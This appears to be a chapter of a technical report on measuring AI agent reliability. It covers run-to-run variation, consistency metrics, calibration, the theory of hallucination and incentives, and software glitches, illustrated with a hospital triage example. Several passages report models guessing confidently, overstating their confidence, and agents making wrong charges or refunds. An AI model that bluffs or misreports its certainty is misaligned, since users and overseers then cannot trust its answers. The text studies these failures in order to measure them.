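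A small chance of choosing a different token at each step adds up over a long text, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the most likely token has a 99% chance at every step, the model will choose it at all 200 steps of a 200-token reply only about 13% of the time. In most replies, a different word does little harm. But a single different token can make an agent call a different tool, and everything the agent does next depends on what that tool returns.

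### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero the same input should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. Horace He explains why in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

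Because of rounding, a long sum can come out slightly different when its terms are added in a different order. In the operations that generate text, the order changes with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, because the software splits up long sums differently for large and small batches. A user's answer can therefore change with the number of other people using the service at that moment, although none of their text gets into it. Many engineers instead blame parallel processing, in which a chip adds up partial results in whatever order they arrive. But the operations that generate text do not depend on which part of the chip finishes first, and when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a parallel chip, it got exactly the same numbers each time.

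Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a language model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, but the texts diverged further after that.

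The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, which required new code for three operations inside the model. With that code, all 1,000 texts were identical, but it ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the old code and 55 seconds with the new code, which fell to 42 seconds after the engineers improved one of the operations.

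These figures come from one request to one model, so they don't give a general rate of variation. The remedy requires changing the provider's server, so customers who reach a model through a website or programming interface can't apply it themselves. Where it is available, it makes faults much easier to reproduce. But the model may still treat two wordings of the same request differently, and a deterministic model can still send a letter to the wrong queue every time.

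### Success at least once and success every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. If p is the probability of success on a task and the runs are independent, then over k runs

- pass@k, the probability of at least one success, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ;
- pass^k, the probability that every run succeeds, is pᵏ.

Both measures are then averaged over the tasks. With more runs, the first rises and the second falls. According to *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), the first measure comes from tests of code generation and the second from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark.

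Nobody knows p, so testers estimate both measures from N runs, of which c succeed. For at least one success, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the unbiased estimate

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of N. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and k is 2. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 44 contain at least one success and 28 contain two, so the estimates are 98% and 62%.

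Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency, which is the mean over tasks of

(2p − 1)².

If a task succeeds with probability p, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of (2p − 1)², which is 0 for a task that succeeds half the time and 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails. If an airline's agent approves the same refund in three runs and denies it in two, its score on that task is 0.04. If the mean score across tasks is c, two runs of the same task agree with probability (1 + c)/2 on average.

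The measures can separate agents that have the same average:

| Agent | Average success | At least one of 8 runs | All 8 runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | over 99.9% | 58% | 0.68 |
| Always succeeds on nine tenths of the tasks and never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

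For a given average success rate, the share of tasks with eight successes in a row is lowest when every task has the same chance of success. The right measure depends on the use. A firm that runs the same report every night needs every run to succeed, while a programmer who can test each attempt may need only one of eight attempts to succeed.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. Pan and colleagues, who cite *Consistency as a Testable Property* (2026) by Raj and others, would require each repeat to leave the stored data correct and cause no side effects. Benchmarks that give partial marks also need a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets its pass mark at 0.75. Moving it between 0.70 and 0.80 made little difference to the ranking of models by success in all three runs, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89, but raising it to 0.90 reduced the correlation to 0.74.

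Recent models differ widely on these measures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for agents run 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, but its estimated rate of success in all 20 runs was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.3%, but second on estimated success in all 20 runs, at 46.9%, behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%. If GPT-6 Astra had a 58.3% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all 20 runs on about one task in 50,000, so its failures must be concentrated on particular tasks.

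Repeated runs can also disagree about a research finding. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed each sample of financial data three times and decided each time whether returns were predictable. For three recent models, all three conclusions matched in 70% to 85% of cases, and any two runs disagreed 12%, 15% and 20% of the time (outcome consistencies of 0.76, 0.70 and 0.60). Qwen3-32B reached the same conclusion three times in 45% of the samples with no real effect and in only 15% of those with a weak one. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 samples of each kind, but an analyst who runs such an agent once cannot tell whether a second run would reverse the finding.

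### What Rabanser and colleagues found

In what is still the broadest comparison, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. Their GAIA tasks are 165 questions with short factual answers. An agent succeeds on a τ-bench task if it leaves the airline's database in the correct final state. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so the variation in those models had to come from other sources, such as batching. For models that reason at length before answering, they used the providers' default settings.

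Outcome consistency was low in all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Their computing use also varied a good deal, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to budget. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. In most models, consistency rose or fell steadily with task difficulty. It was not lowest on medium-hard tasks, as one might expect if agents always passed the easy tasks and always failed the hard ones.

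To test the effect of wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite each instruction five times, using the kinds of typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users write. They divided accuracy on the rewritten instructions by accuracy on the originals, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.75. The scores varied widely. Several models lost much of their accuracy on GAIA, but most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows few sequences of actions, so misreading an instruction does limited damage, while on GAIA it can lead to an entirely different web search.

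Tool faults and changes in data format, such as a 12-hour clock in place of a 24-hour one, hardly affected most models. The result for faults is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the published pseudocode, 20% of calls get a fault, but the test program retries each faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about a tenth of the faults, or 2% of all calls, would reach the agent as failures. Rabanser and colleagues also say that their disturbances cover a small part of what agents encounter in practice.

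After each task, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Newer models' ratings were closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at separating successes from failures. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the quality of these ratings. It excludes rule violations because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Newer models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. A language model judged the violations, so those results include its errors.

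Rabanser and colleagues warn that temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the setting that gives the best accuracy. Using only five runs also makes agents look too consistent. With K runs, the estimated consistency of a task is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average, where p is the agent's chance of success, so with five runs an agent that succeeds half the time would score about 0.20 on average instead of 0. This bias matters less when comparing models tested with the same number of runs. Readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation of an early preprint, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

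When the researchers removed the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, most agents' confidence ratings looked better, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent appear overconfident. Consistency did not improve reliably. An agent can give the same answer every time whether or not the key is right, so repeated runs can't replace checking the answer key.

### Whether better models make the measure redundant

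Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency is worth measuring separately from accuracy. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models are always right, measuring consistency helps to show whether a model fails on a fixed set of tasks, which its developers can debug or block.

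The sceptic is partly right, because outcome consistency distinguishes models less well as accuracy rises. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². It can lie anywhere from 0.04 to 1 at 60% accuracy, but it must be at least 0.64 at 90% and at least 0.96 at 99%. The remaining variation still matters in heavy use, since an agent with a 99% chance of success on each run has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% on the 507 business tasks, and at that level one can infer very little about consistency from accuracy alone.

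### How many trials, and on how many tasks

The calculation for the hospital's 600 urgent letters also works for other test sizes. If n independent trials produce no failures, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. That limit is about 1% for 300 trials, since a system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. For 3,000 trials, it is about 1 in 1,000. Claiming a rate below 1% while allowing one failure takes 473 trials. The tester should set the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, because someone who extends the test after each failure until the result looks good will make false claims more than 5% of the time.

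The trials must also be independent draws from the operating conditions. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks give 300 runs but cover only 30 tasks. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of the tasks its users bring. A random set of 30 tasks will contain none of these 74% of the time, and repeating the runs won't reveal them. A random set of 300 different tasks will miss them only 5% of the time. The 130 τ-bench runs in the study by Rabanser and colleagues covered only 26 tasks, so a perfect score would support only the claim that the agent sometimes fails on fewer than about 11% of such tasks.

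Averages have the same problem. With n tasks and r runs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is

V_tasks / n + V_runs / (nr),

where V_tasks is the variance of the success rate between tasks and V_runs is the average variance between runs of one task. More repeats shrink only the second term. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 20% of the time on the others. For 100 runs in total, ten runs on each of ten tasks give a typical error of 13 percentage points, while one run on each of 100 tasks gives about 5. Unlimited repeats of the ten tasks would reduce the error only from 13.0 to 12.6 points.

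Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs, because a single run per task can't distinguish the three agents in the table. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which used ten runs on each of 500 tasks, criticizes the many papers that report average success from a single run and rarely state the number of runs. Relying on a single run is risky when differences between systems are small. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested 432 agent configurations five times on each of four tasks and attributed about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between runs. If the runs are independent, averaging five of them reduces that share to about 19%.

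A consistent agent can still have an unreliable place in a ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) distinguishes how consistent one agent is from whether a ranking of agents would hold with new tasks, new supporting programs or a new benchmark. It studies the ranking using generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. If one agent is better at refunds and another at seat changes, their ranking depends on the mix of tasks. Testing them on more tasks from the same mix will not settle which is better for an airline with a different mix. Pan and colleagues, citing Srinivasan's *Deployment Decision Reliability* (2026), recommend this kind of analysis before deciding whether to deploy an agent. They also note that the choice of judge can change the result.

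Results by type of task are often more useful than a single figure. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in all three attempts for 31% of the tasks, and in at least one attempt for 54%. It never succeeded on a second group of 18 tasks. More attempts might help with the first group, but the second needs a different model or a person.

### When variation is harmless or useful

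A change in a model's wording matters less than a change in its decision. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran the same prompt eight times on one scientific paper and compared the answers to 44 questions. On a scale where 1 means identical content, answers giving the publication reference had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.66 across all questions. Open-ended questions have many acceptable answers, so low similarity there may show only that the model phrased the same point differently. In the hospital, the wording of a model's explanation could change from run to run without harm if the queue stayed the same.

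Agents can also vary from run to run in which tools they use, in what order, and with what inputs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analysed 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. Where an agent's choice and order of tools stayed much the same, 90.2% of the results were correct, against 61.2% where they varied more. Differences in the inputs had no clear relation to success. Hard tasks may cause both errors and variation in tool use, so making an agent use its tools in a fixed order would not necessarily make it more accurate. Nineteen tasks are also too few for a bank to conclude that inputs can safely vary, since an input may be the amount of a payment.

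Some users want variation. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a perfectly consistent brainstorming tool would offer the same ideas every time, and reply that users can drop or reweight measures that conflict with their purpose. Several attempts also help when someone can recognise a good one, as a programmer can by testing the code. A large gap between a model's rate of succeeding at least once in several attempts and its average success rate shows that it can produce solutions it doesn't produce regularly. Developers may try to make those solutions more frequent through further training, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* warns that the gap neither predicts nor limits what training will achieve.

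Where no such check exists, a system can take the majority answer from several runs. With three independent runs and two possible answers, a 90% chance of being right on a task rises to 97%, but a 40% chance falls to 35%, because each run is more likely to be wrong than right. Majority voting can make the hospital model's answers vary less from run to run on every letter while making them less accurate on the letters it usually misreads.

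## Testing whether a system's confidence reveals its errors

The hospital could limit the damage from letters that its model usually misreads if it knew which outputs to doubt. Most systems produce a number that might help identify them, such as a classifier's score or the confidence percentage a language model generates when prompted. This number is useful only if errors are more common when it is low, so the hospital has to test whether they are.

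### Choosing a threshold

Suppose, to keep the example small, that the hospital has only two queues, urgent and routine. The classifier gives each letter a score from 0 to 1 for "urgent", and the software sends the letter to the urgent queue if the score reaches a threshold. These are invented results for 9,000 test letters, of which 600 are urgent:

| Threshold | Urgent letters caught | Urgent letters missed | False alarms |
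|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 420 | 180 | 140 |
| 0.20 | 540 | 60 | 420 |
| 0.05 | 598 | 2 | 942 |

All three rows use the same classifier. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.05 cuts missed letters from 180 to 2 and raises false alarms from 140 to 942. Total errors almost triple and accuracy falls from 96.4% to 89.5%, but the hospital would much prefer the lower threshold.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a missed urgent letter is k times as bad as a false alarm, and a letter has probability p of being urgent. Sending it to the routine queue has an expected cost of kp, and sending it to the urgent queue has an expected cost of 1 − p. The urgent queue is the better choice when

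p > 1 / (1 + k).

A threshold of 0.05 therefore suits a hospital that considers one missed urgent letter as bad as 19 false alarms. The hospital should choose the threshold on one set of letters and test it on another, because the threshold that looks best on one set does so partly by chance.

No threshold can remove all the errors if the two classes overlap. Suppose 40 letters say only that the patient has felt tired for a month and lost some weight, and 10 of these patients turn out to need urgent care. The classifier gives identical letters the same score, so all 40 go to one queue, which produces either 10 errors or 30. In general, if a share η(x) of the letters with content x are urgent, any rule that sees only the letter gets at least a share

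min(η(x), 1 − η(x))

of them wrong. Averaged over all letters, this is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach from the text, and a larger model can't go below it. A blood test might, because it adds information that the letters don't contain.

### Calibration and discrimination

The cost calculation works only if about 5% of the letters that score 0.05 really are urgent. Calibration is this agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. Testers usually measure it by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one and finding the share of pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence, counting ties as half. A score that ranks answers no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

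A system can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. If a model answers 65% of questions correctly and states 65% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. If the same model states 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, it discriminates perfectly, but a user who takes the 98% at face value will accept the wrong answers.

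The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts N answers into bands by confidence and computes

Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|,

where band b holds n_b answers with mean confidence c_b, and a_b is the share of them that are right. Here is an example with 200 answers:

| Confidence band | Answers | Mean confidence | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
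| Below 50% | 40 | 40% | 14 | 35% | 5 points |
| 50% to 80% | 60 | 70% | 36 | 60% | 10 points |
| Above 80% | 100 | 95% | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 percentage points. Someone who accepts only the top band would expect 5 wrong answers in 100 but get 20. If answers in the same band count as ties, discrimination is 0.70.

A developer can easily close these gaps by reporting 80% instead of 95%, 60% instead of 70%, and 35% instead of 40%. On these 200 answers, this reduces the calibration error to zero. But the bands keep their order, so the discrimination is still 0.70 and the top band still contains 20 wrong answers. Better discrimination requires a score based on different information. Calibration and discrimination are therefore worth reporting separately. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, newer models were better calibrated,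 but their discrimination on GAIA did not improve.

Expected calibration error can also hide mistakes within a band. If half the answers in the middle band have 55% confidence and are right 75% of the time, while the other half have 75% confidence and are right 55% of the time, the band shows no gap at all. The Brier score avoids bands by averaging (c − y)² over the answers, where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected value is

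(c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero when the stated confidence equals p, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating its confidence. The second term remains even when the stated confidence equals p.

### Why language models state false things fluently

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

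Kalai and colleagues trace these errors first to pretraining, when developers fit a model to a huge collection of text. Statements in the text aren't labelled true or false. Spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, so the model learns to avoid misspellings, but nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to labelling pet photographs with the pets' birthdays, which any algorithm would fail to do. The model can still learn from other sentences that a date belongs after "was born on", so it supplies one.

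The central theorem connects generating text with classifying it. Take a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are true and E are false, and assume that the training text contains only true ones. Now make up a quiz. Half of it consists of true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text used for training, and half consists of false statements drawn at random. The language model can take this quiz as a classifier if one counts a statement as "true" whenever the model would generate it with probability above 1/E. The share of false statements in the model's own output is then at least

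2 × (share of the quiz it gets wrong) − V/E − δ.

To see where the factor of two comes from, consider a false statement that the classifier accepts. The model generates it with probability above 1/E, but it makes up only 1/(2E) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to the output errors as to the quiz errors. True statements that the classifier rejects need a different argument, which uses δ, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the accepted statements and their total in the training distribution. If δ is small, the model's total for the rejected statements must also be close to their total in the training distribution. The model gives each rejected statement a probability of at most 1/E, so the true ones can have a combined probability of at most V/E, and the rest of the total must go to false statements.

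Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It concerns the probability that a model produces a text, not the confidence it states in an answer. Training tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the training loss. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, but this is consistent with the theorem only because the model has a large δ and so fits the training text badly.

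For facts that follow no pattern, there is a more specific bound, based on how many of them appear exactly once in training. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample that occurs only once estimates the probability that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in a collection appear once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text will be ones the model has never seen. With 99% probability, the rate of false answers is at least

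s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of the N training examples that ask a question answered only once, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays).

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, we should expect false answers on at least 20% of them. That is approximately true for very large collections. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum of 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for a million. For 10,000 the result is negative, so it provides no useful minimum. An earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, did not include prompts or replies such as "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of this earlier bound also provides no useful minimum when the collection is too large, unless another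 assumption is added.

Models can get even frequently repeated facts wrong. They rarely misstate a country's capital, but they have often invented references to books and articles, even though real publications tend to be mentioned in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. A poor fit between model and task also explains why DeepSeek-V3, which reads text in tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than in letters, miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, counts them correctly.

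### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further to be useful and to say fewer false things. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks work against this. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining, such as by replying "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fairly helpful reply with factual errors.

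Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns none. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). Answering with 80% confidence then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while answering with 70% confidence loses 0.2 points. The rule has the same logic as the hospital's threshold, with the penalty in place of the cost of a missed letter.

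In OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, which of two models ranks higher depends on the scoring. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses one point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. If each wrong answer loses three points, the scores are −201 and −56. Under either penalty, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

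One objection to this account is that benchmarks are not the only source of pressure to sound sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people whose ratings developers use in training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Developers can also penalise wrong answers in their own training, whatever the public benchmarks reward. Three of the four researchers behind this account work or have worked at OpenAI, which is a reason to look critically at an argument that puts so much of the responsibility on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is.

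Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable despite the theorem, because a system that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Recognizing when to abstain does not always require a larger model, either. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some has to assess whether it has enough to answer. Letting a model search the web reduces false answers, but when the search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

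### Tests of the theory

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". According to the 2026 article, follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relation between hallucination, calibration and facts seen once. The article also reports a test of the argument about incentives on four leading models of the time. For each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, a model wrote two independent answers and judged whether they were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were and abstained if they were not.

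The table compares single answers with answers that had to pass this agreement check. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
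| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers from every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved the score of all four models at every penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

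A comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini supports the same argument. When the researchers reran SimpleQA, o4-mini was more accurate, at 20.6% against 16.0%. When they told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without that instruction had come from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

These experiments show that scoring by accuracy penalises caution in finished models, but not that benchmark scoring made the models overconfident. To test that, someone would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare them.

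### Four ways to obtain a confidence score

The easiest measure of confidence to obtain is the probability that a model gives to its own answer. This works best when the answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In OpenAI's 2023 tests on such questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after the reinforcement learning that followed. In longer answers, the probability is divided among different wordings of the same fact, such as two correct versions of Feynman's birthplace. Written reasoning can also make the probability misleading. Once a model has written that a letter describes an emergency, it will give "urgent" a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was wrong.

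A tester can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any wording and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but the stated confidence is often too high. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, most models had a calibration error above 70%. They add that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the maximum if it is always right.

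A model can also act on its confidence by abstaining when it is unsure, without stating a number. In the SimpleQA experiment, the models generally abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold, but they didn't abstain enough. Without the agreement check, all four had negative scores at a penalty of three points, which means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. At a penalty of nine points, fewer than 90% were right. A well-calibrated model would have exceeded both figures, because each was the minimum confidence it needed to answer.

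Comparing a model's repeated answers is a good way to catch guesses that vary. If a model picks a birthday at random from 365 dates, two guesses have a 1 in 365 chance of matching. But if it gives the same wrong date 90% of the time, two answers will match at least 81% of the time. In the SimpleQA experiment, roughly 13% of the answers that passed the check were wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. Adding more copies of the same model may not help much. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on one model tended to fail together. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, 1% of errors will get past both when their misses are independent, but up to 10% will when they miss the same ones.

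Conformal prediction takes any of these scores and uses past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate. Suppose the hospital sets its threshold at the third-lowest score among its 600 urgent letters, with two of them below it. If a new urgent letter is equally likely to take any of the 601 places in the combined ranking, it will fall below the threshold only if it takes one of the bottom three, which has a probability of 3/601, or just under 1 in 200.

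The guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of 600 letters that the hospital might have collected. For the set it has, there is about a 42% chance that the true rate of missed letters exceeds 1 in 200. To bring that chance below 5%, the hospital would have to set the threshold at the lowest of the 600 scores and miss none of them. The guarantee also covers urgent letters only as a whole, not each condition separately. If both missed letters came from the five patients with pressure on the spinal cord, the system would have missed 40% of that group.

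All of this depends on the new letters resembling the old ones. Conformal prediction requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Redesigning the referral form breaks this assumption, and Pan and colleagues point out that streaming data break it too, because they often depend on earlier data.

Unfamiliar inputs can also make a score rise when it should fall. Many classifiers add up the evidence to get a total z and report 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) as the probability. If a new form prints each symptom twice and the classifier counts both mentions, a total of 2 becomes 4 and the score rises from 0.88 to 0.98, although the letter contains no new information. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* claims that language models are especially badly calibrated on rare and unfamiliar questions, but it cites earlier work instead of reporting its own measurements.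 The hospital can measure the effect by computing calibration and discrimination separately for letters from a new site or on a new form.

Errors a model learns from its training data are harder to find. A model trained on labels that underrate one group's illness can be confident and consistent, and can appear well calibrated because the test labels contain the same mistake. The hospital therefore needs to extend its label audit to a random sample of the letters the system was most confident about, hiding both the old label and the system's answer from the consultants. Finding no errors in 300 such letters would support a claim that the error rate is below about 1%, not counting mistakes the consultants share with the model.

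## Finding glitches in software, data pipelines and hardware

A confidence score describes only the input that reached the model. If scanning software drops the second page of a letter, a hospital's classifier can be confident about the first page and still send the patient to the wrong queue. This is a glitch, because the same model would answer correctly with the right input and sound equipment. The hospital can test for a glitch by rerunning a failed case with the original letter on a machine it trusts. If the answer is now right, something around the model is faulty. If it is still wrong, the model probably learned the wrong thing. When answers vary from run to run, the hospital has to repeat the case several times in both the original setup and the trusted one, then compare how often each fails.

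Pan and colleagues put both kinds of fault in one class, technical component failures, which includes wrong predictions, changed data formats and server faults. That grouping is reasonable for deciding which part of a system to look at, but the faults need different repairs. Retraining will not restore a missing page, and it may teach the model to rely on first pages alone.

A glitch during training is harder to classify, because the model keeps the resulting mistakes even when it runs on faultless equipment. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes one in TRL, a widely used software library for training language models. The affected training method gives each token in a model's answer its own ratio, which corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the answer. In one calculation, a faulty line replaced each token's ratio with the average for the whole answer, so two tokens with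 ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 would both have got 1.0. The training loss still fell as usual, and a contributor found the fault only by comparing the code with the specification published for another model. The owner of a model trained with this code would have to correct the code and train again.

### Data pipelines

Suppose the hospital's classifier also reads a blood measurement, haemoglobin, from a field on the referral form. In the training data the unit was grams per decilitre, in which 13 is about normal and 7.5 means severe anaemia. The classifier adds up its evidence for "urgent" as

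z = b − 0.5 × (h − 13),

where h is the haemoglobin value and b is the evidence from the rest of the letter, and the score is again 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For an anaemic patient with h = 7.5 and b = −1.5, z is 1.25 and the score is 0.78, well above the threshold of 0.05.

One Monday the laboratory switches to grams per litre, so the patient's result arrives as 75. The form accepts it because it is still a number. The pipeline limits haemoglobin to the training range, 4 to 20, so it passes 20 to the model. This makes z −5 and the score 0.007, and the letter goes to the routine queue. No component reports an error. A healthy patient's 135 also becomes 20, but this only lowers a score that was already low, and most letters still reach the right queue. Few people will complain that the hospital sees somewhat fewer urgent referrals.

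Missing values cause similar errors. If the pipeline fills an empty field with the normal value of 13, an anaemic patient whose letter gives b = −3.5 gets a score of 0.03 instead of 0.32 and drops below the threshold. The model may also have learned to treat a blank as mild evidence that a case is not urgent, because in past letters a blank perhaps meant that the doctor saw no need for a blood test. When the link to the laboratory fails, a blank is not evidence of anything about the patient. A separate marker for "missing" would let the model distinguish a blank from a normal result, but not identify why the value is missing.

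Training-serving skew occurs when a system computes a feature differently in training and in use. Suppose a model uses the number of appointments each patient had in the past three months. The developers computed the training counts a year later from complete records, but the live system reads a copy that lacks the latest two weeks. A patient whose only appointments were four in the past ten days would have a count of four in the training data and zero in the live system. Testing on held-out letters would not show the difference, because their counts also came from the complete records.

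### Anthropic's three bugs of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account of glitches in the software that runs a language model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found three overlapping bugs, two of them on servers with Google's TPU chips.

| Bug | What went wrong | Extent | Introduced, first fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Short requests went to servers configured for very long ones | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August, 4 September |
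| Output corruption | A misconfiguration gave high probability to tokens that should be rare, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Three models; no share published | 25 August, 2 September |
| Token selection | A compiler bug could remove the most probable token from consideration | Confirmed for one model, suspected for two; no share published | 25 or 26 August, 4 September |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from normal feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. It closed its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

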